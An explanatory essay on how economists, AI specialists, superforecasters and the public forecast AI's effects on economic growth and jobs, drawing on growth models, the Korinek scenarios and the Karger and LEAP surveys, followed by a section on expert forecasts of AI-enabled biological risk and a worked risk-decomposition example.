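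The other feedback runs through research. Once someone discovers a better chip design, every factory can use it at once, so growth in living standards depends heavily on how many people look for new ideas. AI that can do research removes the limit set by the number of human researchers. Better AI makes more discoveries, and some of those discoveries make AI better or computing cheaper. But new ideas also get harder to find, so this process may not accelerate. It speeds up if a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of 11%, but if the further improvement is only 9%, each round is smaller than the last.

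Both kinds of feedback weaken if some essential tasks still need people. Suppose a legal case requires 90 hours of research and drafting and 10 hours in court. If AI does the research and drafting instantly, a lawyer can handle ten times as many cases, but further improvement in the AI's research and drafting won't raise that number. If AI takes over a fraction s of the work and the rest takes as long as before, output per worker can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level. The limit is 1.25 times for 20% of the work, twice for 50%, ten times for 90% and a hundred times for 99%, with no limit at 100%.

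This is why it matters so much whether a model allows full automation or stops just short of it. Growth can still be fast with a bottleneck. An economy that took 20 years to reach the tenfold limit would grow by an average of 12% a year, faster than China in its best decades.

The legal example is extreme because no amount of extra drafting can replace an hour in court. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) explains that when this elasticity is below one, the work AI can't do still holds back output even if AI becomes far more productive at everything else. Research has the same problem. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate both ordinary production and the search for ideas, but tasks that are hard to replace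 still slow growth.

Spending also tends to move towards the bottlenecks. If software becomes nearly free and nursing doesn't, nursing takes up a larger share of the economy, and further improvements in software add less to the total. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lowers its forecast to account for this kind of effect. Korinek and Suh point out that resources in fixed supply could also hold back growth, since land would still be scarce even if AI could do every job.

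### One model, three economies

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put very different assumptions about AI through the same equations. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the work in September 2026. Korinek is the economist behind the 18% scenario, and Jones is one of the economists behind the model with bottlenecks in research. Their three scenarios for the United States at the start of 2030 look like this:

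| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
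| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, growth would be 2%, so AI adds less than half a percentage point in the modest scenario and more than 13 points in the extreme one. In the modest scenario, AI affects 4% of tasks, close to Acemoglu's 4.6%, and TFP rises by the same 0.7%, though by 2030 instead of over a decade.

The model treats autonomy, the share of AI's work that it does without a worker, as a separate input. To a first approximation, that share has no effect on total factor productivity, because a cost saving counts the same whether AI assists someone or replaces them. It does affect GDP, because when AI takes over a task completely, owners build more capital to do the work and the displaced workers can do something else. Under the paper's approximate formula, with the substantial scenario's other inputs, output per worker rises by about 5% if AI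 only assists people and by about 9% if it does three quarters of its work alone.

Capital also explains why GDP rises much more than TFP. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. An economist could therefore report 13% for TFP and an AI researcher 32% for GDP for the same future.

The scenario reaches 15.4% growth without full automation or explosive research. AI performs less than a third of all tasks, and the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues consider that 0.6% a likely lower bound, because they tie research budgets to GDP and leave out most of the ways research could speed up automation. The growth comes mainly from AI spreading very quickly and capital keeping up, and both assumptions are debatable. Because the model ends in 2030, it can't show whether growth would stay that high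 after AI's spread slowed. It also leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which could push growth higher.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

In ten of the fourteen forecasts on Cunningham's list, AI adds at most 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. It adds 18 points in Korinek and Suh's forecast and 30 in GATE's. One explanation for such gaps is that forecasters disagree about AI rather than about economics. This explanation fits Cunningham's observation that most academic forecasts assume no growth in AI's capabilities. If that assumption is why those forecasts are so low, the same economists should forecast much more growth when they assume far more capable AI.

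Using standard economic tools, economists such as Korinek and Suh get growth rates that most of their colleagues would find absurd when they assume full automation. In the Anthropic model, changing the assumptions about AI and its use is enough to move the forecast from something like Acemoglu's to something like Korinek and Suh's.

But the argument works only if "assumptions about AI" is defined broadly. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect two and a half times as many tasks as in the modest one, which is a claim about AI. People also use it three times as often on those tasks, which depends as much on managers, regulators and customers as on AI itself. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the gap to three questions: which tasks AI can learn, whether institutions will let it spread, and whether it can automate innovation. The second question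 is largely about economics and politics, and it separates Goldman Sachs from the OECD. Both expect AI to do useful work, but Goldman Sachs forecasts 1.5 extra percentage points of annual productivity growth, while the OECD's estimates are closer to 0.5.

Some forecasters seem to expect powerful AI without a transformed economy. Cunningham notes that in October 2025 the median forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, implied rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic trends. If the same people made both sets of forecasts, that would be evidence against the idea that people's beliefs about AI fully determine their economic forecasts. It isn't clear that they did. Cunningham also points out that the median can be smooth even if each forecaster expects a dramatic change, because they may disagree about when it will happen.

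Cunningham's list is weak evidence of a split between professions, since only one of its forecasts, GATE's, comes from an AI research organisation. The economists' forecasts also depend on each other, so their agreement partly reflects a shared method. The European Central Bank and the IMF both adapted Acemoglu's method, and the Bank for International Settlements took its assumption of 1.5 points from earlier forecasts, including Goldman's.

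Published forecasts are also a selected sample, since an economist who thinks AI will make no measurable difference has little reason to write a paper about it. The forecasts measure different quantities over different periods, and even careful comparisons can be wrong. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts, but that compares 0.71% over ten years with 18% in one. On an annual basis the ratio is about 250, though it still compares TFP with total output.

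A model's output is not necessarily anyone's opinion. Korinek has co-written work that projects 2.8 extra points of growth, work that reaches 18% and now a model that gives anything from 2.4% to 15.4%. These figures are compatible because each follows from different assumptions. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so nobody can work out from the figures what Korinek expects, let alone what economists expect.

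In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would master various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. With the median answers as inputs, the model produced results close to the substantial scenario. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half. The survey didn't compare professions, so it can't show whether the disagreement between economists and AI specialists is about AI or about economics. Testing that requires both groups to forecast growth for the same stated level of AI, as Karger and colleagues asked them to do.

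## Surveys that ask economists and AI specialists the same questions

When Karger and colleagues put identical questions to economists and AI specialists, the two groups gave similar odds that AI would advance quickly and the same median forecast of economic growth for the next few years. But when they assumed rapid progress in AI, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median AI specialist expected 5.3%.

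The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Of the AI specialists, 27 worked for companies that develop or apply advanced AI and 25 worked on AI policy.

Respondents first gave odds for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. As well as the software milestones described earlier, the scenarios covered research and robots:

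- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

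The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so someone could assume the rapid scenario and still expect few factories to have bought the robots by 2030.

### What the groups forecast

Respondents forecast the economy once based on their own view of AI's progress and once for each scenario. The odds below are averages and the other figures are medians. Growth is the annual average over the five years before the date shown, and labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

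| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Odds of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Odds of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Growth, 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth, 2030, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth, 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, 2050, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
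| Participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Participation, 2030, if progress is rapid | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation, 2050, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

For comparison, growth averaged 2.4% over the five years to 2025, and participation stood at 62.6% in January 2025.

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth for 2030 is higher than eight of the nine forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected from government agencies, banks and other bodies, most of which are close to 2%. No group forecast growth close to the 30% in Epoch's model, even with rapid progress in AI. American growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, so the economists' 3.5% would nearly match the postwar boom. It would also make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in their main forecast.

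Economists and AI specialists make similar forecasts about jobs. The median economist expects 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 59.2% if it progresses slowly. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 11 million people in today's adult population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. They caution that AI may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the rapid and slow scenarios would probably differ in other ways too.

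The AI specialists expected faster growth than the economists did, but worse outcomes for workers and the median household. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, they expected workers to receive 40% of national income in 2050, while the economists expected 45%. They also expected higher unemployment (8% against 6%) and lower median household income ($95,000 against $100,000).

### What the remaining gap could reflect

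Different odds on the scenarios can't explain the gap in the 2050 growth forecasts. The median economist expects growth of 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and the median AI specialist expects 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%. Weighting those figures by each group's own odds gives 2.6% for economists and 3.7% for specialists. If the groups swapped odds and kept their growth forecasts, neither result would change by as much as a tenth of a point. (The specialists' 3.7% is higher than the 3.0% in the table because medians don't combine neatly, but the comparison still shows how little the odds matter.)

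The gap between economists' and AI specialists' forecasts for 2050 may reflect disagreement about AI, not just about economics. The scenarios specify only what AI can do in 2030, so an economist who thinks progress will then level off and a specialist who thinks it will continue for another twenty years can accept the same scenario but expect very different AI in 2050. For 2030 itself, when both groups were supposed to assume the same AI, their forecasts differ by only 0.4 points, which could be chance with samples this small. The specialists' higher forecast for 2050 in the slow scenario also fits this explanation, since they may expect AI that disappoints in 2030 to catch up later.

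Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists surveyed expected workers to use generative AI in 62% of working hours in 2050, and the AI specialists expected 60%. The specialists forecast faster growth, but this doesn't seem to be because they expected more workers to use AI. However, the question was about AI that assists people, so the answers may not cover work that AI does on its own.

Other answers give some evidence that the groups differ over this unassisted work. Under the same assumptions, both groups' median forecast for TFP growth was 2.5% a year. Any GDP growth beyond that has to come from more labour or capital. The specialists expected a slightly smaller labour force than the economists, so the extra growth they forecast would have to come mostly from capital, meaning machines, computers and the AI running on them. In the growth models, AI that replaces workers instead of assisting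 them can raise GDP much more than TFP. The specialists also forecast a lower share of income for workers, which fits this explanation.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Respondents answered each question separately, so the medians taken together may not match any one respondent's view. TFP is also an economist's concept, and a software engineer who had never forecast it might well have stayed close to the historical figures on the screen.

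The specialists also disagreed among themselves much more than the economists did. For 2050 with rapid progress, a quarter of the specialists expected growth of 10% or more, while another quarter expected 3.1% or less, which is below the economists' median. The middle half of economists fell between 3.0% and 4.5%. So the gap between the professions comes largely from specialists who expect an economic transformation, and many other specialists make forecasts similar to those of economists.

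### How much of the disagreement is about AI?

Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the disagreement among economists comes from different beliefs about AI's progress. They measured disagreement as variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because it can be divided into parts that add up exactly to the total. For this calculation, they merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one and kept the rapid scenario separate.

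Their appendix illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Both are also unsure what growth would be in each case, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of a miss) of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise. The calculation has four steps:

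1. Draw a large number of growth rates at random. For each one, toss a coin to choose A or B, choose a scenario using that person's odds, and then choose a growth rate from the range that person gives for the scenario. The variance of all the draws is 6.05.
2. Compare the two scenarios. Rapid progress accounts for a quarter of the draws, and those draws average 7.6%, close to A's 8% because A supplies four out of five of them. The other draws average 2.24%. The distance between these averages contributes 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)², or 5.39, to the variance.
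3. Split the 5.39. Suppose A and B both used the average growth rates of 7.6% and 2.24% but kept their own odds. A would then forecast 4.38% overall and B would forecast 2.78%. The variance between those two forecasts is 0.65, and it comes from disagreement about AI's progress. The other 4.74 arises because neither of them knows which scenario will happen.
4. Split the remaining 0.66, which is variation within the scenarios. The forecasters' own doubts about growth in each scenario contribute 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6², or 0.47. The last 0.19 comes from A and B expecting different growth in the same scenario.

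Applied to the real growth forecasts, the same method gives these shares of the total variance:

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, 2030 | AI specialists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI specialists, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth in a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth in a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
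| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030 comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Nearly all the disagreement among them is about what AI of a given ability would do to growth. By itself, that disagreement would give their growth forecasts a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with less than 0.1 for disagreement about AI's progress. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham's view, that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects.

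Economists still disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because most of them think rapid progress would add only about a percentage point to growth by 2030. If they all thought it would add 20 points, the same spread of odds would make their forecasts differ much more. In the example of A and B, where rapid progress adds more than five points, disagreement about AI's progress matters more than disagreement about its effects.

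These shares describe disagreement among economists, not the gap between economists and AI specialists. The separate analysis of AI specialists gives much the same result for 2030. In their forecasts for 2050, the specialists disagree with each other about AI's effects considerably more than the economists do. They disagree most about labour-force participation, where disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 62% of the variance in their forecasts, compared with 40% for economists.

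Growth forecasts vary about as much in the combined group as among economists or AI specialists alone. For 2030 the standard deviation is 1.49 points among economists, 1.51 among specialists and 1.50 in the combined group. For 2050 the figures are 2.17, 2.29 and 2.24. Combining the groups would widen the spread if the two professions forecast very different growth, so knowing someone's profession would hardly help to predict their overall growth forecast.

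The method somewhat reduces the differences between the groups. To stop a few extreme answers from dominating, Karger and colleagues capped the growth distributions at 10%, so someone who expected 30% growth counted the same as someone who expected 10%. The cap matters most for AI specialists, since a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 10% or more for 2050, assuming rapid AI progress. They also left out people whose odds and growth ranges couldn't be reconciled, including 22% of the specialists otherwise eligible for the 2030 growth analysis.

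Merging the slow and moderate scenarios causes a different problem. If two economists disagree about whether AI progress will be slow or moderate, the method counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics rather than about AI. This probably doesn't overturn the result, because the economists' median forecasts for 2030 in the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. Even if half the economists were certain of slow progress and the other half of moderate progress, this gap would account for about 4% of the total variance, so most of the 16.1% would remain.

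Karger and colleagues themselves raise a harder objection, that respondents may have pictured different AI under the same label. The rapid scenario combines AI capabilities in research, writing, business and robotics. If one economist imagined AI that barely meets the description and another imagined AI that far exceeds it, the analysis would treat the difference between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

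Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the scenarios usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This offers some reassurance about which abilities respondents had in mind, but less about how far beyond the threshold they thought AI would go, since people may not write down assumptions they haven't noticed making.

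### Why economists expect so little change

The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet the median economist expected economic growth to stay close to its recent rate. Respondents explained their forecasts in writing, and Karger and colleagues sorted the reasons using a language model and manual checks.

Economists most often gave slow and uneven diffusion as their reason for expecting powerful AI to have only a modest effect on growth. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to measurably raise productivity. One economist, who expected regulation to cause further delay, wrote, "Power plants and robots need to be built first." Others cited shortages of chips and energy, and the time it takes to build data centres.

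Many of the economists' reasons for forecasting low growth had little to do with how capable they thought AI would become. They expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of AI's benefits. Some doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. A few thought rapid AI progress could itself reduce growth, by leading many people to leave the workforce or by causing social unrest or something worse. One economist allowed for a catastrophe that destroyed most of civilisation and reduced growth to zero.

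Karger and colleagues also looked at the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030. These people emphasised scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh demographic and political obstacles. Some questioned whether American GDP would still be a useful measure, because it might not include economic activity in space, or because the United States might no longer exist.

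The economists' reliance on history partly supports the base-rate explanation. But the leading reasons were broadly similar in every group, which would be surprising if the professions were starting from different historical records. Superforecasters were the only group whose leading reason was the historical growth trend, yet assuming rapid AI progress, they expected faster growth in 2050 than the economists did.

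The survey's website displayed past data prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those data. That would have pulled every group's forecasts towards the same recent figures, making the professions look more alike than they are.

### Who answered, and who did not

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI specialists, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. The team later removed 26 of them for not meeting the criteria for their group. The team already knew the superforecasters, and 38 of 54 (about 70%) took part. The survey took eight hours on average and paid economists and specialists $100 an hour, a rate unlikely to attract many senior engineers at AI companies.

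Especially few people from industry responded. The team sent about 2,200 invitations to company staff, including some duplicates, and got 27 respondents. Roughly four-fifths of the invitations went to people at companies the team had selected for raising large sums of money, not for having built a leading model. The industry group therefore shouldn't be treated as representative of the people building the most advanced AI.

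Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The respondents were younger, less experienced and more often European than the people the team had invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and location, which changed the results very little, but they could not correct for interest in AI or optimism about it. They did not correct the AI specialists' results, which they say describe only the people who answered.

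Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may lack the most extreme believers in rapid progress. The survey also had no scenario for people who expect AI in 2030 to go far beyond its "rapid" description. Both problems could make the gap between economists and AI specialists look smaller than it is. Low response could also have made the gap look larger, if the economists who replied were unusually sceptical or the specialists unusually excited, and nothing in the survey rules that out.

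### A panel of several professions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) makes the same kind of comparison with more people and a much wider range of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes it as an attempt to map the views of experts and the public on AI's future capabilities, use and effects.

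The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the computer scientists are professors. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the first three surveys, which covered work, science, medicine, energy and everyday use of AI. The institute compared every pair of professions on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly implied more progress in AI. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. About 5% would do so by chance if the professions had identical views. The institute concluded that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers largely predict similar futures,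 and questioned the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI while company employees are enthusiastic.

The tests could easily have missed a moderate difference between the professions, so failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Each group had only about 70 to 120 members, and they disagreed widely among themselves. On drug discovery, for example, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected no more than a tenth.

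People can also make similar forecasts for incompatible reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 that asked panellists to forecast the value of AI companies and the construction of data centres. Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, but their written reasons differed. Some treated high valuations and rapid building as signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without companies hiring more staff.

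A shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues, which LEAP members answered in February 2026, brings out this kind of hidden disagreement. The respondents included 54 economists, 126 AI specialists and 51 computer scientists, a group the original survey did not have. Their median answers were:

| | Economists | AI specialists | Computer scientists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
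| Odds of rapid progress | 20% | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Growth, 2030, if progress is rapid | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Growth, 2050 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth, 2050, if progress is rapid | 4.0% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Participation, 2050, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 55.8% |

All three professional groups expected the economy to be growing by 3% a year in 2050. When they assumed rapid progress, the economists' median rose by one percentage point, the computer scientists' by two and a half and the AI specialists' by three. Their agreement on 3% hid this difference, as in the earlier example of the imaginary forecasters Ana and Ben.

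The computer scientists thought rapid progress was less likely than the economists did, but expected it to have a larger effect on growth and jobs. This contradicts the usual explanation that people who work on AI forecast more growth because they expect AI to improve faster. The two groups' forecasts also differed for 2030, when respondents were meant to be assuming the same AI. That counts against the idea that the groups disagree only because they expect different progress after 2030, although they may still have read the rapid scenario differently.

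The February survey also makes it less likely that the original gap was due to chance. Its sample was larger and recruited separately, and its AI specialists again expected faster growth than its economists under rapid progress. In both samples, though, the middle halves of the two groups' forecasts overlap. For 2050 with rapid progress, the middle half runs from 3.1% to 5.6% among LEAP's economists and from 3.7% to 11.1% among its AI specialists.

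### Company leaders and the rest of the field

The panel's forecasts differ much more from those of the people who run AI companies. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That May, he said AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In August, Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, replied "Your estimates are about right" to someone who had written that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

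The median expert on the panel expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% that past trends would imply. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but the wording of the question led to a dispute over how to interpret that figure.

Forecasts of disaster differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades that it attributes to Amodei with the panel's 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The periods and definitions don't match exactly, but those differences probably explain at most a small part of the twelvefold gap.

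Comparing a panel's median with one person's opinion exaggerates the difference between groups, because some panellists no doubt agree with Amodei. Still, the panel's industry members did not stand apart from the economists, which suggests that working in the AI industry is not enough to produce forecasts like his. Company leaders may know more about unreleased systems than most of their staff, but they also have reasons to describe their products as world-changing. In public debate, people often treat the leaders' forecasts as the view of AI researchers in general, which makes the professions seem further apart than they are in the surveys.

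### How opinions moved in 2026

In April and May 2026, LEAP members again answered a question from the first survey about how important AI would be by 2040. They rated it on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

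These figures compare the same people at two dates, so they reflect changed opinions, not a changed sample. The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved because the superforecasters changed their views more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, four months of argument did not bring the superforecasters closer to the experts' view of AI risk. New AI systems came out steadily in the nine months between the LEAP surveys, and these may have been more persuasive than argument. However, the LEAP question was about the importance of a technology, which is a different and less alarming subject than human extinction.

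On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037.

The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition and a different group of experts, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts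 did.

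## Expert forecasts of AI's effect on biological risk

Biologists have answered conditional questions similar to those Karger and colleagues asked economists. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

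The institute then described 13 hypothetical achievements by large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and asked how each would change the forecast if it happened by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The institute also asked separate questions about a scenario in which AI had enabled many non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and then added safeguards to that scenario.

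| What the experts assumed | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Oddly, the median expert was slightly more worried by an AI's test score than by half of all non-experts acquiring a dangerous skill. Respondents may have taken the score as a sign that the AI was also powerful in other ways, or the difference may be noise.

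No single company could arrange all the safeguards in the last row. Companies would have to keep their leading models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Major economies would have to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can adapt an openly released model in private, and TIME reported in July 2025 that DNA sellers had no legal duty to screen.

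### What the fivefold rise means

TIME's headline on the survey was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. An epidemic of 100,000 deaths, however, would be far smaller than COVID-19. The fivefold increase also comes from comparing the 1.5% forecast if AI passes the test with the 0.3% overall forecast, which already allowed for the chance that AI would pass in time. By the formula from the first section, someone who gives both forecasts can't give AI more than a one-in-five chance of passing. Someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance must forecast about 0.17% if it fails, so passing the test multiplies the risk by nine.

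Most respondents expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Anyone who shared the median expert's views should then have raised their forecast from 0.3% towards 1.5%, but a later survey suggests that forecasters did not. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about an outbreak in 2028. Their median forecast was again 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

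The second survey had a different mix of people, some of whom may not have heard about o3's result. Passing a test may also seem less alarming once it has happened without a disaster following. The conditional question may also have inflated the answers, because people asked how much a striking advance would raise the risk may feel they should name some increase. When the first survey came out, the institute planned to question the same experts again, which would help separate these explanations.

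### Two similar groups, each deeply divided

Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts in the 2025 survey, although their forecasts on engineered pathogens had differed a hundredfold in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The newer survey, however, asked about a much smaller disaster than extinction, and one only a few years away.

The experts were different too. More than half of the tournament's biorisk experts were graduate students, while 78% of the experts in the 2025 survey had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Some had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, so the sample may lean towards people who already took the danger seriously. Neither group consisted of AI researchers, so the survey can't show whether AI researchers expect more biological harm from AI than biologists do.

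Forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues disagreed widely around the median of 0.3%. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap that is much larger than the fivefold effect of an AI advance. The 15 people who best predicted the results of a related laboratory trial were also divided, with the middle half of their forecasts ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%.

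*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, found the same pattern on a narrower question. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and estimated the yearly chance that an individual or very small group would start an epidemic. The median expert estimate was 0.2% (90% range 0.01% to 1%). It rose to 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) if AI could coach many more people through the laboratory work and planning. Uncertainty within each group was much larger than the difference between the groups. However, the reviewers could see Righetti's own estimates, which could have drawn their medians together.

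Opinions did converge in the survey by Parry and colleagues. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after seeing one another's forecasts and learning that chatbots had helped novices less than most had predicted. The median forecast fell slightly, to 0.2%, and the range of the middle half of forecasts narrowed notably. The tournament's participants, whose views had barely moved, had no comparable experiment to discuss. Some of the convergence may be conformity, since respondents saw the group's answers at the same time as the evidence.

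### From a thin record to a probability

Forecasters have almost no past cases to start from. Righetti cites a review in which bioterrorist attacks killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. No attack in those fifty years came near 100,000 deaths, but the record is too short to distinguish reliably between a 0.3% and a 1.5% annual chance of one that deadly. The probability of fifty years without such an attack would be 86% at an annual chance of 0.3%, and still 47% at 1.5%.

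Parry and colleagues treated an accidental release as human-caused, which complicates the count of past events. A forecaster who believed that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory would start with at least one human-caused event, while one who didn't might start with none.

To get further, Righetti breaks an attack into stages:

1. How many people have the resources?
2. What share of them could do the technical work?
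3. What share would avoid being stopped?
4. What share would try in a given year?
5. What share of attacks would grow into an epidemic?
6. How many people would die?

Multiplying the first five gives the yearly chance of an epidemic, as long as that chance is small, and the sixth turns it into expected deaths.

This example uses invented numbers to show how AI can affect a risk estimate. Each year, 100 novices try to cause an epidemic. One in 100 completes the technical work, one in 20 of those escapes detection, and one in 100 of the resulting attacks causes a large epidemic. The yearly risk from novices is therefore 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. Skilled groups add 0.10 percentage points, and laboratory accidents add 0.15.

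| | Novices | Skilled groups | Accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| AI doubles novices' technical success | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.35% |
| Twice as many novices also try | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| AI also doubles skilled groups' success | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.55% |

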